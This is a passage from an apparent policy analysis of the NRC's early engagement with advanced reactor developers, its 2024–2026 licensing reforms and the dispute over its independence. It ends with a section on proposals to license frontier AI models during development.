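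The concern matters especially at the NRC, which Congress created to separate regulation from promotion. Finan pointed out that two of the agencies she admired, the FAA and the FDA, have a duty to promote as well as regulate. She thought the NRC could borrow their methods without taking on a duty to promote.

The NRC's first safeguard is a limit on the advice that staff can give. A designer may not submit several approaches in a white paper and ask the staff to pick one, because "it is inappropriate for the NRC to act as a consulting organization." The designer has to propose an approach and defend it. In practice the limit is fairly loose, because a designer can revise the paper in response to the staff's objections and submit it again. After a few rounds, the staff may have influenced the design almost as much as if they had chosen it.

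Openness gives outsiders some protection against private deals. Most technical meetings are public, and a designer who wants to keep part of a topical report secret must also supply a version for publication. The NRC can refuse a request for secrecy if the designer has marked a whole page as confidential to hide a few numbers. Discussions about scheduling can be private, and the Nuclear Energy Institute told designers that NRC staff are responsible for keeping those discussions away from matters that belong in public. But informal contacts like Holtec's are harder for outsiders to follow, and the public version of a report may leave out data an independent expert would need to check it.

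Most early feedback is also non-binding, which is another safeguard. Staff who commented favorably on a white paper can still change their minds. This protects the later review but makes the comments less useful to investors, who wanted answers they could rely on. Topical reports give investors more certainty but make it harder for the staff to reconsider.

The ACRS reviews some of the staff's evaluations of topical reports, which can provide a second opinion from people who did not advise the designer. But the committee's early review may replace later scrutiny. The NRC staff expected early review to reduce how many issues the committee would examine in the full application, and Finan counted this as a benefit. If the committee misses a problem in a topical report, it may therefore be less likely to examine that issue again. The 2025 order narrowing the committee's work makes this more of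 a concern.

NuScale's experience is some evidence that early contact does not make reviewers lenient. After more than eight years of talks, the NRC staff still challenged the company's emergency valves and would not accept its case for the steam generators. But in both cases they were questioning the designer's claims. It would be harder for them to withdraw an approval they had published and the designer had relied on for years.

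## Whether early engagement improved reviews, 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2025, four developers of unfamiliar reactors applied for licenses. The NRC rejected the application from Oklo, whose early talks had settled little, and approved projects from Kairos Power, TerraPower and X-energy, which had done more preparatory work with the staff. The pattern fits the NRC's advice to designers, but the companies also differed in what they asked for, how much money they had and when they applied.

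| Project | Early contact and topical reports | License sought | Planned staff review | Filing to decision | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo, Aurora | Meetings by 2018; no approved report on its accident or equipment methods | Combined license | 36 months | 22 months | Denied January 2022; in early talks again by 2024 |
| Kairos, Hermes | From 2018; some reports approved before filing, others during the review | Construction permit, test reactor | 21 months (took 18) | 27 months | Under construction |
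| Kairos, Hermes 2 | Built on the work for Hermes | Construction permits, two test reactors | 14 months | 16 months | Permits issued November 2024 |
| TerraPower, Kemmerer | From about 2021; at least seven reports approved after filing | Construction permit, power plant | 19 months, after two cuts | 23 months | Under construction since April 2026 |
| X-energy, Long Mott | From 2018; staff check of a draft safety report in 2023 | Construction permit, power plant | 18 months | 19 months | Permit issued November 2026; Dow has not decided to build |

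The planned times cover only the staff's review after they accept an application. The time from filing to decision also includes the acceptance check, the hearing and the Commission's vote.

### What was missing from Oklo's application

In March 2020 Oklo applied for a combined license to build and run Aurora, a reactor at Idaho National Laboratory that would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates and condenses, would carry heat out of the core. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, this was the first combined license application for an advanced reactor that the NRC accepted for review.

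Oklo argued that Aurora could control the chain reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive material without "safety-related" equipment, the class that must meet the NRC's strictest standards. It also used its own method to identify the maximum credible accident, the worst accident the design would have to withstand. Much of the remaining review depended on these two claims. If Oklo had wrongly ruled out a serious accident, its case for using ordinary equipment could also fail.

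The NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter denying the application, describes the history of the case. The staff found large gaps in the application as soon as it arrived. Normally they would have listed the gaps and given the company up to about six months to fill them. Instead, in June 2020, they accepted the application and created a two-step review. They allowed five months to settle four basic matters: the maximum credible accident, the classification of equipment, the scope of the quality assurance program, and which regulations applied. They would then set a schedule for the full review.

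The staff held public meetings with Oklo in August, sent written questions in September and began auditing the company's records in October. They asked how Oklo had arrived at its accident analysis and why it thought it did not need safety-related equipment. In November they told Oklo that its answers did not contain enough technical information. By then they had resolved only the question of which regulations applied.

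In December 2020 Oklo asked the staff to pause the review. It returned in July 2021 with two topical reports, which described its methods in general terms instead of directly answering the questions about Aurora. The staff found that the reports contained concepts rather than methods another engineer could repeat. They sent Oklo a list of eight areas that needed more information and met with the company three times in September. Oklo revised both reports in October, but the staff found no substantial new information. On January 6, 2022, they refused to review the reports and denied the application.

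The NRC made no finding that Aurora was unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

### Why Oklo's early meetings did not help

Before applying, Oklo had met with NRC staff to discuss the core design, accident risk, security, radiation protection and several other subjects. The staff had also approved its quality assurance program and its plan for protecting sensitive security information, two of the seven subjects on which the NRC later encouraged every designer to seek early approval.

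In the denial letter, the staff said the talks had been of limited use because Oklo had not incorporated their feedback into the application and had changed the design or the reasoning behind it after some of the meetings. For example, Oklo had helped test an early version of an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyze and how to classify equipment. It then based its application on a different method, which it had barely discussed with the staff. In Oklo's defense, the NRC did not formally endorse the industry method until June 2020, three months after Oklo applied.

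Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, told Morning Consult that the company was disappointed in how the NRC had communicated. He said the agency had signaled enthusiasm about the topical reports and the application at a November 2021 meeting, weeks before the denial. He expected a delay of a few months and still planned to start Aurora by 2025, but the reactor did not start by then.

The staff had listed the missing information in writing in June 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, so Oklo had plenty of warning that its application was in trouble. It had better grounds for its complaint to the NRC that, without a review schedule, it did not know when or how the agency would review the application. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the case and found in *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors*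 (2023) that the NRC had no written procedure for scheduling the review of an incomplete application. By making an exception for Oklo, the staff had started a review they could not plan. Sending the application back in 2020 might have saved both sides money.

Oklo also told GAO that the denial had a "chilling effect" on private investment in advanced reactors and led at least one other company to reassess its risks.

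Before applying again, Oklo gave the NRC a licensing project plan in September 2022 that set out the discussions it wanted to have first. *Advanced Reactor Program Status* (Veil, 2024) listed Oklo among the companies in pre-application talks. Andrea Veil, the NRC official who wrote the paper for the Commission, had also signed the denial. Oklo decided to file its next application in parts, and in 2025 the staff checked a draft of the first part for gaps. By then Aurora had grown to 75 megawatts, 50 times its original output, so much of the earlier analysis would no longer have applied.

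In 2025 the Department of Energy also selected Oklo for a program that lets the department, rather than the NRC, authorize test reactors. Starting a reactor under this program would not show whether better preparation had solved Oklo's problems with the NRC.

### Kairos asked for less and supplied more

Kairos also proposed an unfamiliar reactor and applied before the staff had approved all its methods. Its topical report on graphite, for example, was still under review. But the staff could evaluate the methods Kairos submitted, and a construction permit let the company answer some questions later, whereas the combined license Oklo sought required a complete design at the start.

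The staff finished their safety review of Hermes in 18 months. Veil compared this with a published schedule of 21 months and the NRC's standard 36 months for a construction permit. The review cost Kairos about $6 million in direct charges. At the NRC's full 2025 rate of $318 an hour, that would pay for about 19,000 hours of staff time, less than a tenth of the hours NuScale counted for its design certification. In December 2023 the NRC issued Hermes a construction permit, the agency's first for a reactor not cooled by water. The Atomic Energy Commission had issued the earlier permits of this kind.

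Kairos had already applied in July 2023 to build Hermes 2, a pair of test reactors with the same technology on the same site. The staff planned to review it in 14 months, seven fewer than they had planned for Hermes. They also expected to save time with a shorter environmental review, since they had finished a full one for the site only months earlier. The seven-month saving came mostly from having just reviewed a very similar reactor, and it was slightly larger than the six months that the NRC offers designers for completing its full list of early engagement activities.

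The review went less smoothly for Abilene Christian University in Texas, which had applied to build a small research reactor fueled by molten salt. During the review, the university told the NRC staff that it planned significant changes affecting several parts of its safety report. In September 2023 the staff told the university that the schedule would have to be reconsidered, because they could not tell how long the open questions would take to resolve. As with Oklo, design changes had made some of the earlier work less useful.

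### Faster permits for two power plants

Kemmerer and Long Mott are better evidence than Hermes of what a commercial developer can expect, because both are full-size power plants.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build Kemmerer Unit 1, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff had started a readiness assessment of the draft application only that January, which left the company little time to fix any gaps. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the staff still finished a draft safety evaluation early, in February 2025, and cut four months from the schedule. In July they moved the deadline up again, to the end of 2025. They attributed the second change to a smaller role for the ACRS under the May 2025 executive order on the NRC.

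The NRC issued the permit on March 9, 2026, and construction began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026) reports that X-energy had been talking to the NRC about its gas-cooled reactor since 2018. NRC staff assessed X-energy's draft safety report in late 2023 and sent comments in February 2024. Long Mott Energy, the Dow subsidiary that would own the plant, applied more than a year later, in March 2025. That left far more time to act on the comments than TerraPower had.

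The staff completed the Long Mott safety evaluation on October 30, 2026, just within their 18-month schedule, and the NRC issued the construction permit in November. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the agency had proved it could do "rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines." X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, credited the NRC's efficient work and reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years. Both comments appear in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

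The project is behind its original timetable despite the quick permit. In 2023 Dow expected to start building in 2026 and finish by the end of the decade, according to Nuclear News' *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. Dow now expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If its board approves the plant, construction could begin later this decade and the plant could start up early in the next. Engineers still have to finish the design, and Dow has to decide whether it can afford the plant.

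### What else could explain the difference

Early engagement probably helped, but its effect can't be measured from the five applications, which came from four developers, because there was no pair of applications for similar reactors and the same type of license that differed mainly in how the developers had prepared.

The type of license alone could explain much of the gap between Oklo and the others. Oklo might have done better if it had applied only for a construction permit, although the staff would still have needed a convincing account of which accidents could happen.

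Hermes also had an advantage because it is a test reactor and will not generate electricity for customers. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to regulate research and test facilities as lightly as safety allows, so the Hermes review time is a poor guide to how long the review of a commercial plant would take.

A well-funded company can prepare better for a review because it can afford experienced licensing staff, more tests and early fees. According to GAO, the Department of Energy agreed to provide $1.98 billion for TerraPower's demonstration plant and $1.23 billion for X-energy's, covering up to half the cost. The department was looking for designs that the NRC could license within the decade, so it may have picked companies that were already likely to succeed. Its awards also gave the companies a strong reason to prepare well, because they had to license, build and start their reactors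 within seven years unless they got an extension.

Political deadlines make the recent reviews hard to compare with the earlier ones. The NRC tied Long Mott's 18-month schedule to the 2025 executive order, which applied regardless of how much a company had prepared. In June 2025 the agency also shortened its standard review times by an average of about 47 percent. It planned to finish reviewing the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project, a small light-water reactor in Tennessee, in November 2026, the same month as Long Mott, even though Long Mott's reactor type was unfamiliar and Clinch River's was not. This suggests that policy strongly influenced the schedules.

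The Kemmerer review is somewhat better evidence that early work helped, because the staff were already ahead of schedule in February 2025, three months before the order. But they could have been ahead for other reasons, such as a good application or a cautious original schedule.

Oklo's case more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that meetings do little to shorten a review if the applicant later changes its method or does not supply the evidence the staff requested. Oklo had years of contact with the NRC and still applied without agreement on how to choose the worst accident to analyze.

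### Whether review time has moved outside the official clock

A month before the Oklo denial, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance published *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021), which argued that early engagement could cost a company many millions of dollars without a clear benefit. It pointed out that NuScale, despite years of early talks, still received more than 1,500 formal questions and got no reduction in the standard review time.

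Companies also said that informal understandings depended too much on individual reviewers. These could disappear when the NRC assigned different people to the application. In many meetings the designer did most of the talking and learned little about what the staff thought, so some companies saw filing an application as a quicker way to get an answer. Filing can go very badly, as it did for Oklo, although Oklo's application at least forced the staff to state their objections in writing.

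Gilbert and colleagues preferred the approach of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves liquefied natural gas terminals. Its staff mark up a company's draft environmental documents before the company applies, showing exactly what to change. Gilbert and colleagues wanted similarly specific comments from the NRC and a short letter at the end of early talks summarizing what the two sides had resolved. They also wanted the later review shortened by nine to twelve months instead of six, with no fixed list of documents that every designer had to submit.

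Their most important objection was that early engagement is itself a kind of review, so a shorter review after filing may only mean that the staff did more of the work beforehand. The NRC could then report faster licensing while companies waited just as long and paid just as much.

The record partly supports them. Kairos and X-energy both began talking to the NRC in 2018, about five years before the Hermes permit and eight years before the one for Long Mott. The official review took only about 18 months of each period. The NRC also classed some of the work on TerraPower's methods as "pre-application" activities even after the company had applied. Its status report lists seven topical reports in that category that the staff approved between April and August 2025, more than a year after TerraPower filed. They covered matters as important as how much radioactive material an accident could release.

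But in the years since the first meeting, the companies were also designing their reactors, testing materials and raising money. That work would have taken years under any regulator, so not all of the time should be counted as waiting for the NRC. A company can also use an approved topical report for more than one plant. Veil reported that since 2018 the staff had reviewed nearly 100 topical reports and white papers, on average 33 percent faster than the NRC's standard schedules for topical reports. That is encouraging, though a quick response to a white paper is less useful than an approval.

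A fairer measure would count the time from the first document a company submits for substantive review to the final decision, and all the staff hours the company pays for in between. By that measure, the savings would almost certainly be smaller than in the NRC's figures. Early engagement could still be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to an earlier license, because a designer who learns of a problem before applying can usually fix it more cheaply.

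### Too few reviewers

Early engagement adds to the staff's workload years before an application arrives. In its 2023 audit, GAO reported that the NRC division responsible for advanced reactors had 57 fewer people than it needed. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2021, the agency's budget for licensing new reactors shrank by an average of 15 percent a year, and the number of staff by 16 percent. Meanwhile, the NRC expected many more applications.

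The companies applying for licenses also competed with the NRC for experts, and some could pay them more. Nearly all the developers that GAO interviewed had hired former NRC employees to guide them through licensing. This may improve applications, but it takes experienced people away from the agency that reviews them. It also makes a designer more likely to lose the reviewer who understood its reactor.

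The NRC offered bonuses for hard-to-fill jobs and let some staff work entirely from home, but it had no benchmarks for judging whether these measures worked. It had also formed a core team of specialists for each application, to keep the same people involved throughout. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought the teams built trust and continuity, while others doubted that the NRC would have enough teams once several companies applied at the same time.

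GAO also criticized the NRC's message to designers about early engagement. The NRC called it voluntary, but in its letter to Oklo it cited the company's limited participation as part of the explanation for the denial. GAO concluded that participation looked like "an unwritten rule." It recommended that the NRC finish its engagement guidance, write procedures for incomplete applications, measure whether its hiring incentives worked, and explain how designers should deal with the ACRS. The NRC generally agreed and issued the final engagement guidance in 2024.

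Staffing fell further in fiscal year 2025, when the NRC hired 117 people and lost 290 from a workforce of about 2,800. In the second half of that year it hired 12 and lost 175. These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many reactor reviewers left. The Kemmerer and Long Mott reviews still finished on or ahead of schedule, so the losses did not prevent quick reviews of the NRC's priority projects. It is harder to know whether smaller projects got less attention, or whether reviewers had less time to follow up on a doubtful calculation.

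### Faster reviews and safer reactors

A shorter review saves money, but it is not evidence of a safer reactor. The staff might finish sooner because the designer has already fixed the main problems, or because the staff asked fewer questions or left more of them for the operating license.

Early contact can plausibly make a design safer, because engineers can still move a pipe or add a valve without rebuilding anything. PRISM, a sodium-cooled reactor that the NRC reviewed in the 1980s and 1990s before any application, is a rare example. After the staff's draft report in 1989, PRISM's designers added a containment dome above each reactor and another way to shut it down, partly in answer to the staff's concerns. PRISM was never built, so these additions were never tested in operation.

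NuScale is a less encouraging example. The company held long early talks with the NRC but changed its emergency valves only after tests during the formal review.

To find out whether early contact made Hermes, Kemmerer or Long Mott safer, an investigator would have to compare successive versions of each design and learn why engineers changed them. A revised topical report is not enough, because it may only explain the same reactor more clearly. Engineers also change designs to cut costs or raise power, and may later describe the result as a safety improvement. The best evidence would be a specific hazard that NRC staff raised before the company applied, followed by a physical change to the design and a test showing that the change worked.

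## Fixed deadlines and the dispute over the NRC's independence, 2024 to 2026

While NRC staff were reviewing Kemmerer and Long Mott, Congress and President Trump were changing the agency. In 2024, Congress made early talks with the NRC cheaper for reactor designers. A year later, the president ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), a history written for a nonprofit that supports new energy technology, calls these reforms broader and deeper than any before them. Supporters expect the reforms to remove delays that did not make anyone safer. Critics fear that it will be harder for the NRC to refuse a reactor that the White House wants.

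### Lower fees and a new mission

The ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024 with strong support from both parties. It created the reduced hourly rate that developers of advanced reactors pay through September 2030, so they can bring the staff more questions for the same money. The Act also let the NRC hire some staff more quickly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it gave the agency two years from accepting an application to finish public hearings on it.

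Congress also told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The old mission was to license and regulate radioactive materials to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Under the January 2025 version, the NRC protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

The legal test for a license stayed the same, so the new wording matters mainly when the staff decide borderline cases. Longstreth and colleagues think a regulator can acknowledge the benefits of nuclear power and still be independent. But the new mission brings the NRC a little closer to the promotional role that Congress chose not to give it in 1974.

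### An order to decide within 18 months

In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against very remote risks and ignoring the risks of other energy sources. POWER Magazine reports the main figures behind the charge: the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

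These figures prove little about licensing, because orders for new reactors had slowed before the accident at Three Mile Island, and companies never started building most of the reactors that later received combined licenses.

The order required the NRC to replace its nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor of any type. Caps on the fees the agency could charge would enforce the deadlines. The NRC also had until November 23, 2026, to revise its regulations and guidance. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported 21 proposed rules due by July and six more final rules in preparation.

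So far the NRC has adopted the caps but not the binding deadlines, which it plans to address separately. The caps cover requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation, which seems to include topical reports as well as license applications. In August 2026 the agency gave its staff instructions for managing the caps, with examples of what might count as a failure by the applicant.

The caps address a fair complaint, since an agency that bills by the hour has little financial reason to finish. But difficult questions can come up late in a review, as they did with NuScale's steam generators. The staff may therefore most need extra hours after a review has reached its cap, when the NRC has to pay for them itself.

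| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reduced fees under the ADVANCE Act | In force until September 30, 2030 |
| Part 53 | In force since April 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | In force since May 15, 2026 |
| Fee caps | In force since August 17, 2026 |
| Binding 18-month deadline | Not yet in NRC regulations |
| 553-page licensing overhaul | Proposed July 1, 2026 |
| Use of evidence from government-authorized reactors | Final rule issued October 22, 2026 |
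| Narrower ACRS reviews | Announced November 12, 2026; not yet in effect |

### Part 53, seven years later

Work on Part 53 began long before the order. When Congress was considering the idea in 2018, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report predicted that a new set of rules would take several years to write and probably wouldn't speed up licensing. The rules did take several years. Congress required them in 2019, and the NRC held more than 30 public meetings, but developers still worried that the draft would not help them. The agency revised it and issued the final version on March 30, 2026.

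In an earlier draft of Part 53, the NRC aimed for a level of safety equivalent to that of existing commercial plants, but gave designers more freedom in how to achieve it. This could shorten early talks about unfamiliar reactors, because designers would spend less time arguing over which rules for water-cooled plants applied to them. Longstreth and colleagues report that early assessments found significant improvements for designs that qualify. Kemmerer and Long Mott both received their permits under Part 50, so neither is evidence of how well Part 53 works.

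### What the 553-page proposal would change

The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend rules on almost every stage of a plant's life. Public comments were due by August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Patel reports that NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters the Commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. That would be after the order's deadline.

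The proposal would make certified designs easier to change. A company could change many Tier 1 design descriptions without an exemption if the change passed a screening test like the one for Tier 2 details. The company would still need a license amendment to change the ITAAC, but would no longer need a separate exemption. After the plant reached full power, the Tier 2 process would apply to all its remaining Tier 1 commitments.

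The NRC also could no longer reopen a certification just to make plants more uniform, and it would no longer consider whether an exemption would make plants less uniform before granting it.

The evidence for these changes comes from Vogtle. The NRC never refused an exemption there solely because the change would make the plant less standard, and it found that analyzing the loss of standardization created work without yielding useful insights. In 2024 Vogtle's operator asked to convert all its Tier 1 and Tier 2* information to Tier 2. The NRC replied that this was a policy question for the Commission, and the operator withdrew the request. The proposal would give the operator much of what it wanted.

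Vogtle is good evidence that the old test added paperwork, but weaker evidence that plants will stay similar without it, because its two new reactors share a site and an operator. If several companies each make small changes to the same design at different sites, their plants may differ more, though the NRC does not expect the differences to cancel the benefits of standardization.

One proposed change would tighten the rules. In 2012 NRC staff noticed that a company could alter some equipment meant to limit a severe accident, or permanently take it out of service, without first asking the agency. The proposal would close this gap by applying the screening test to all such equipment.

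Companies could also start building earlier. They could install parts of a plant without NRC permission if the work could not affect an important safety function, and they would classify the parts themselves. A general license, a standing permission with conditions attached, would let them begin other construction once the NRC had accepted their application for review. This could save months, but it would also let a company invest more before the NRC had decided whether to approve the plant, creating the kind of momentum toward approval that Justice Douglas objected to in 1961.

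The proposal has no section on pre-application engagement, so white papers, topical reports and readiness assessments would remain as they are. It would let license holders change some methods of analysis without approval if they used an NRC-approved program for checking computer models. Early site permits would no longer expire, but holders would have to update time-sensitive findings after 20 years to keep them settled. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $802 million with future savings discounted by 7 percent a year.

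### Hearings at the start instead of the end

The NRC changed its hearings through separate rules. The Commission used to hold the mandatory hearing near the end of a case to check whether the staff's review was adequate, according to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) moved these hearings to the beginning and changed their purpose to public engagement and the exchange of information.

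People near a proposed plant will now be able to speak while the company can still change its plans cheaply. But the hearing will come before the staff have evaluated the application, so it can no longer test their conclusions. Longstreth and colleagues go further and want Congress to abolish mandatory hearings, which they think add time and cost without helping the public take part. Opponents can still seek a contested hearing during the staff's review.

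### Evidence from reactors the NRC did not approve

Executive Order 14300 also sought a faster approval route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had tested and shown to work safely. It told the NRC to focus only on new risks from commercial use and not revisit risks that either department had already addressed.

The October 2026 rule leaves the NRC more to decide than that instruction suggests, because an applicant must still show how the earlier authorization and any changes since then meet NRC requirements. Under Part 53, the applicant must show that the safety features work together under all the conditions they might face.

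Hanson points out that the Atomic Energy Act still requires the NRC to make its own finding of adequate protection. The information a company gave the Department of Energy may or may not be enough for that finding.

NRC staff can also watch the other departments' reviews. Groom (2025), in *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants*, told NRC managers to treat this observation as pre-application engagement. The Department of Energy first agrees on safety requirements with the developer, then reviews a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half complete. After approving the final analysis, it checks that the plant and its operators are ready. Startup tests include "hold points" that the developer must pass before moving on.

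If the developer invites them, NRC staff can observe selected parts of this process, ask questions and share concerns with the department, but they have no authority over the department's decision. The developer normally has to supply the documents, because the department cannot share them without the developer's consent.

A working reactor can provide evidence that scaled-down models and calculations cannot, but a few months of operation cannot reveal much about rare accidents. Hanson's main concern is secrecy. Unlike the NRC, the Department of Energy does not have to publish its technical reviews, and he asks whether the public will be able to challenge the department's conclusions when a company later seeks an NRC license. He also doubts that the department can be as rigorous as the NRC and still finish much sooner, and less rigorous reviews would give the public less reason to trust them.

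### A narrower role for the outside experts

The rule the NRC announced in November 2026 would focus the ACRS on significant safety issues, including first-of-a-kind designs, emerging problems and technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy," Newsroom America reports. Nieh said the change would concentrate the committee's expertise "where it matters most," and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported it.

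There is a good case for it. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance interviewed regulators, NRC staff, and current and former committee members. The Alliance concluded that the committee's reviews of light-water reactors were too long and generally not useful, but that its reviews of new designs were valuable. If the committee has already examined a design, a second full review for an identical plant is unlikely to find much.

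Someone has to decide what counts as novel before the committee reviews it, and may miss an important feature. The weak shield building on the AP1000 and the unstable flow in NuScale's steam generators were problems in light-water reactors. Each involved an unusual feature, so the committee could still have reviewed it under the new rule, but only if someone had recognized the feature's importance in time.

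A significant objection could still stop the rule, as happened with the AP1000 renewal.

### What the reformers can show

Reformers can point to faster work as well as procedures that changed no decisions. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC finished its technical review of Kemmerer 11 percent under budget. They also cite early data on applications to raise the output of existing reactors, which showed review schedules 40 percent shorter and staff effort 45 percent lower after a series of workshops. Better preparation probably explains much of the improvement, because the workshops began in 2024, before the executive order, and companies also had better computer models and combined application materials to avoid repeated analysis.

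Political pressure can also lead to better regulation. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it focused more on real risks and less on minor violations. The NRC replaced its system for overseeing operating plants within about two years, after trying the new one at eight reactors. Both the industry and a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the result.

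The current rewrite covers far more, and the agency had only 18 months for more than 25 rules. Longstreth and colleagues support many of the reforms but warn against "arbitrary timelines" that cut short necessary analysis. They think the NRC should set expectations for timing and have enough staff to meet them.

### Changes in commissioners, staff and outside scrutiny

Critics' first concern is who controls the agency. In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, then a commissioner. The administration also placed staff from its cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, at the NRC, where they helped with the new rules. At a Senate hearing that September, Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, warned that these actions could undermine public support for it. Republican Shelley Moore Capito said the order complemented the ADVANCE Act by setting clear deadlines.

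A separate executive order, 14215, also gave the White House more influence over the NRC's rules by requiring the agency to send proposed rules to the president's regulatory review office. The NRC encourages designers to show it unfinished work, and before the order it often did the same with its rules, publishing draft wording and revising it after hearing from companies and the public. Longstreth and colleagues report that it can no longer do this, and they want the practice restored.

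Even supporters have had trouble keeping up with the NRC's proposed rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026. In the group's comments on the licensing overhaul, McGuire asked the NRC to check its rules for contradictions and to keep the guardrails needed for adequate protection.

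The order called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing, and the NRC lost far more people than it hired in fiscal year 2025. In 2026 the agency overhauled its Differing Views Program, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes*. The program gives employees a formal way to disagree with agency decisions, as John Ma did over the AP1000's shield building. How well it works matters more when managers are under pressure to meet a deadline.

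The president has more ways to influence the NRC than he had in 2024, and outsiders have less time to examine its rules. None of this shows that the agency has approved an unsafe reactor.

### Nuclear power for AI data centers

Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf connect this pressure to AI companies' demand for electricity. They cite requests for 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They argue that the AI industry's urgency has led governments to weaken nuclear safety standards and regulators' independence, with claims about an AI arms race as the justification.

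There is direct evidence that AI is part of the motive. In another executive order signed the same day, Executive Order 14299, Trump told the Departments of Energy and Defense to deploy advanced reactors at government sites, including for AI data centers. But Congress had been pushing for faster licensing since at least 2019, before the current demand from data centers, so AI can explain only part of the pressure.

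Guerra and Khlaaf also object to attacks on the principle that plants should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable." In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing that requirement from its rules. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the agency would keep its specific exposure limits, which are based on the assumption that even small doses carry some cancer risk. Critics of the principle argue that it forces plants to spend heavily to reduce doses that are already very low.

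They also worry that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that will supply them, which could put commercial deadlines ahead of a careful safety culture. They oppose using AI to draft licensing documents because engineers are supposed to work out why a plant is safe as they write. Long Mott already has its permit but, by their figures, may not start up until early next decade, so a shorter NRC review would do almost nothing for data centers that need power in 2028.

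### Early talks and the freedom to refuse

The breeder reactor near Detroit that reached the Supreme Court in 1961 shows what can go wrong when a regulator commits itself too soon. In 1956, before the Atomic Energy Commission had finished its review, its chairman told Congress that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The ACRS found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the commission granted the permit anyway. Years later, a problem with the flow of sodium coolant melted two fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, but the accident inspired a book called *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Longstreth and colleagues consider that title badly exaggerated, but they think the episode shows how easily a regulator can lose public trust.

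Early engagement saves time and money only if NRC staff are free to tell a designer that an idea will not work, and the designer believes the NRC will refuse the application if the problem remains. The NRC met with Oklo for years and still denied its application.

A deadline can support this kind of early work if designers expect the NRC to reject an unready application after 18 months, because they then have a strong reason to settle the hardest questions before filing. A designer who expects approval by that date regardless can leave those questions open and shift the time pressure to the reviewers.

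The staff could also meet the deadline by shifting more work into the pre-application period. Longstreth and colleagues report that other federal agencies delayed starting the clock when they had short deadlines and too few people. The Kemmerer and Long Mott reviews cannot show which of these habits will develop, because the staff found both applications acceptable. A better test will come when a favored project nears its deadline with a serious safety question unanswered.

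## Proposals to involve regulators before and during AI training, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, executives, lawmakers and researchers have proposed that a government agency examine frontier models before developers finish them. The most detailed proposal follows the US process for approving new aircraft. Several others mention the NRC, but very few draw on its pre-application engagement or design certifications.

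### The first calls for a license

In April 2023, Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee that the United States needed "a licensing regime" for AI. He wanted it to cover models still in development and the computing power used to build them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a federal agency to license the creation of models above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licenses that would depend on risk management, testing before release, controls on data and the reporting of harmful incidents. Under their proposal, the licensing agency could also audit applicants.

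*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) lists these statements and counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the supporters. But Salvador found that nobody had yet worked out a detailed scheme. In particular, it was unclear what the agency would do during the months a model was in training.

### Why a license to release a model might come too late

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulation should start before a model is released. It discussed a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop one. Its 24 authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

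The main reason given for involving regulators during development was that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Someone could steal or leak it. The company's staff and hired testers use it during development, and the company may never release it, instead using it to create other products. A regulator who could watch development would also learn about the technology sooner and could update the rules faster.

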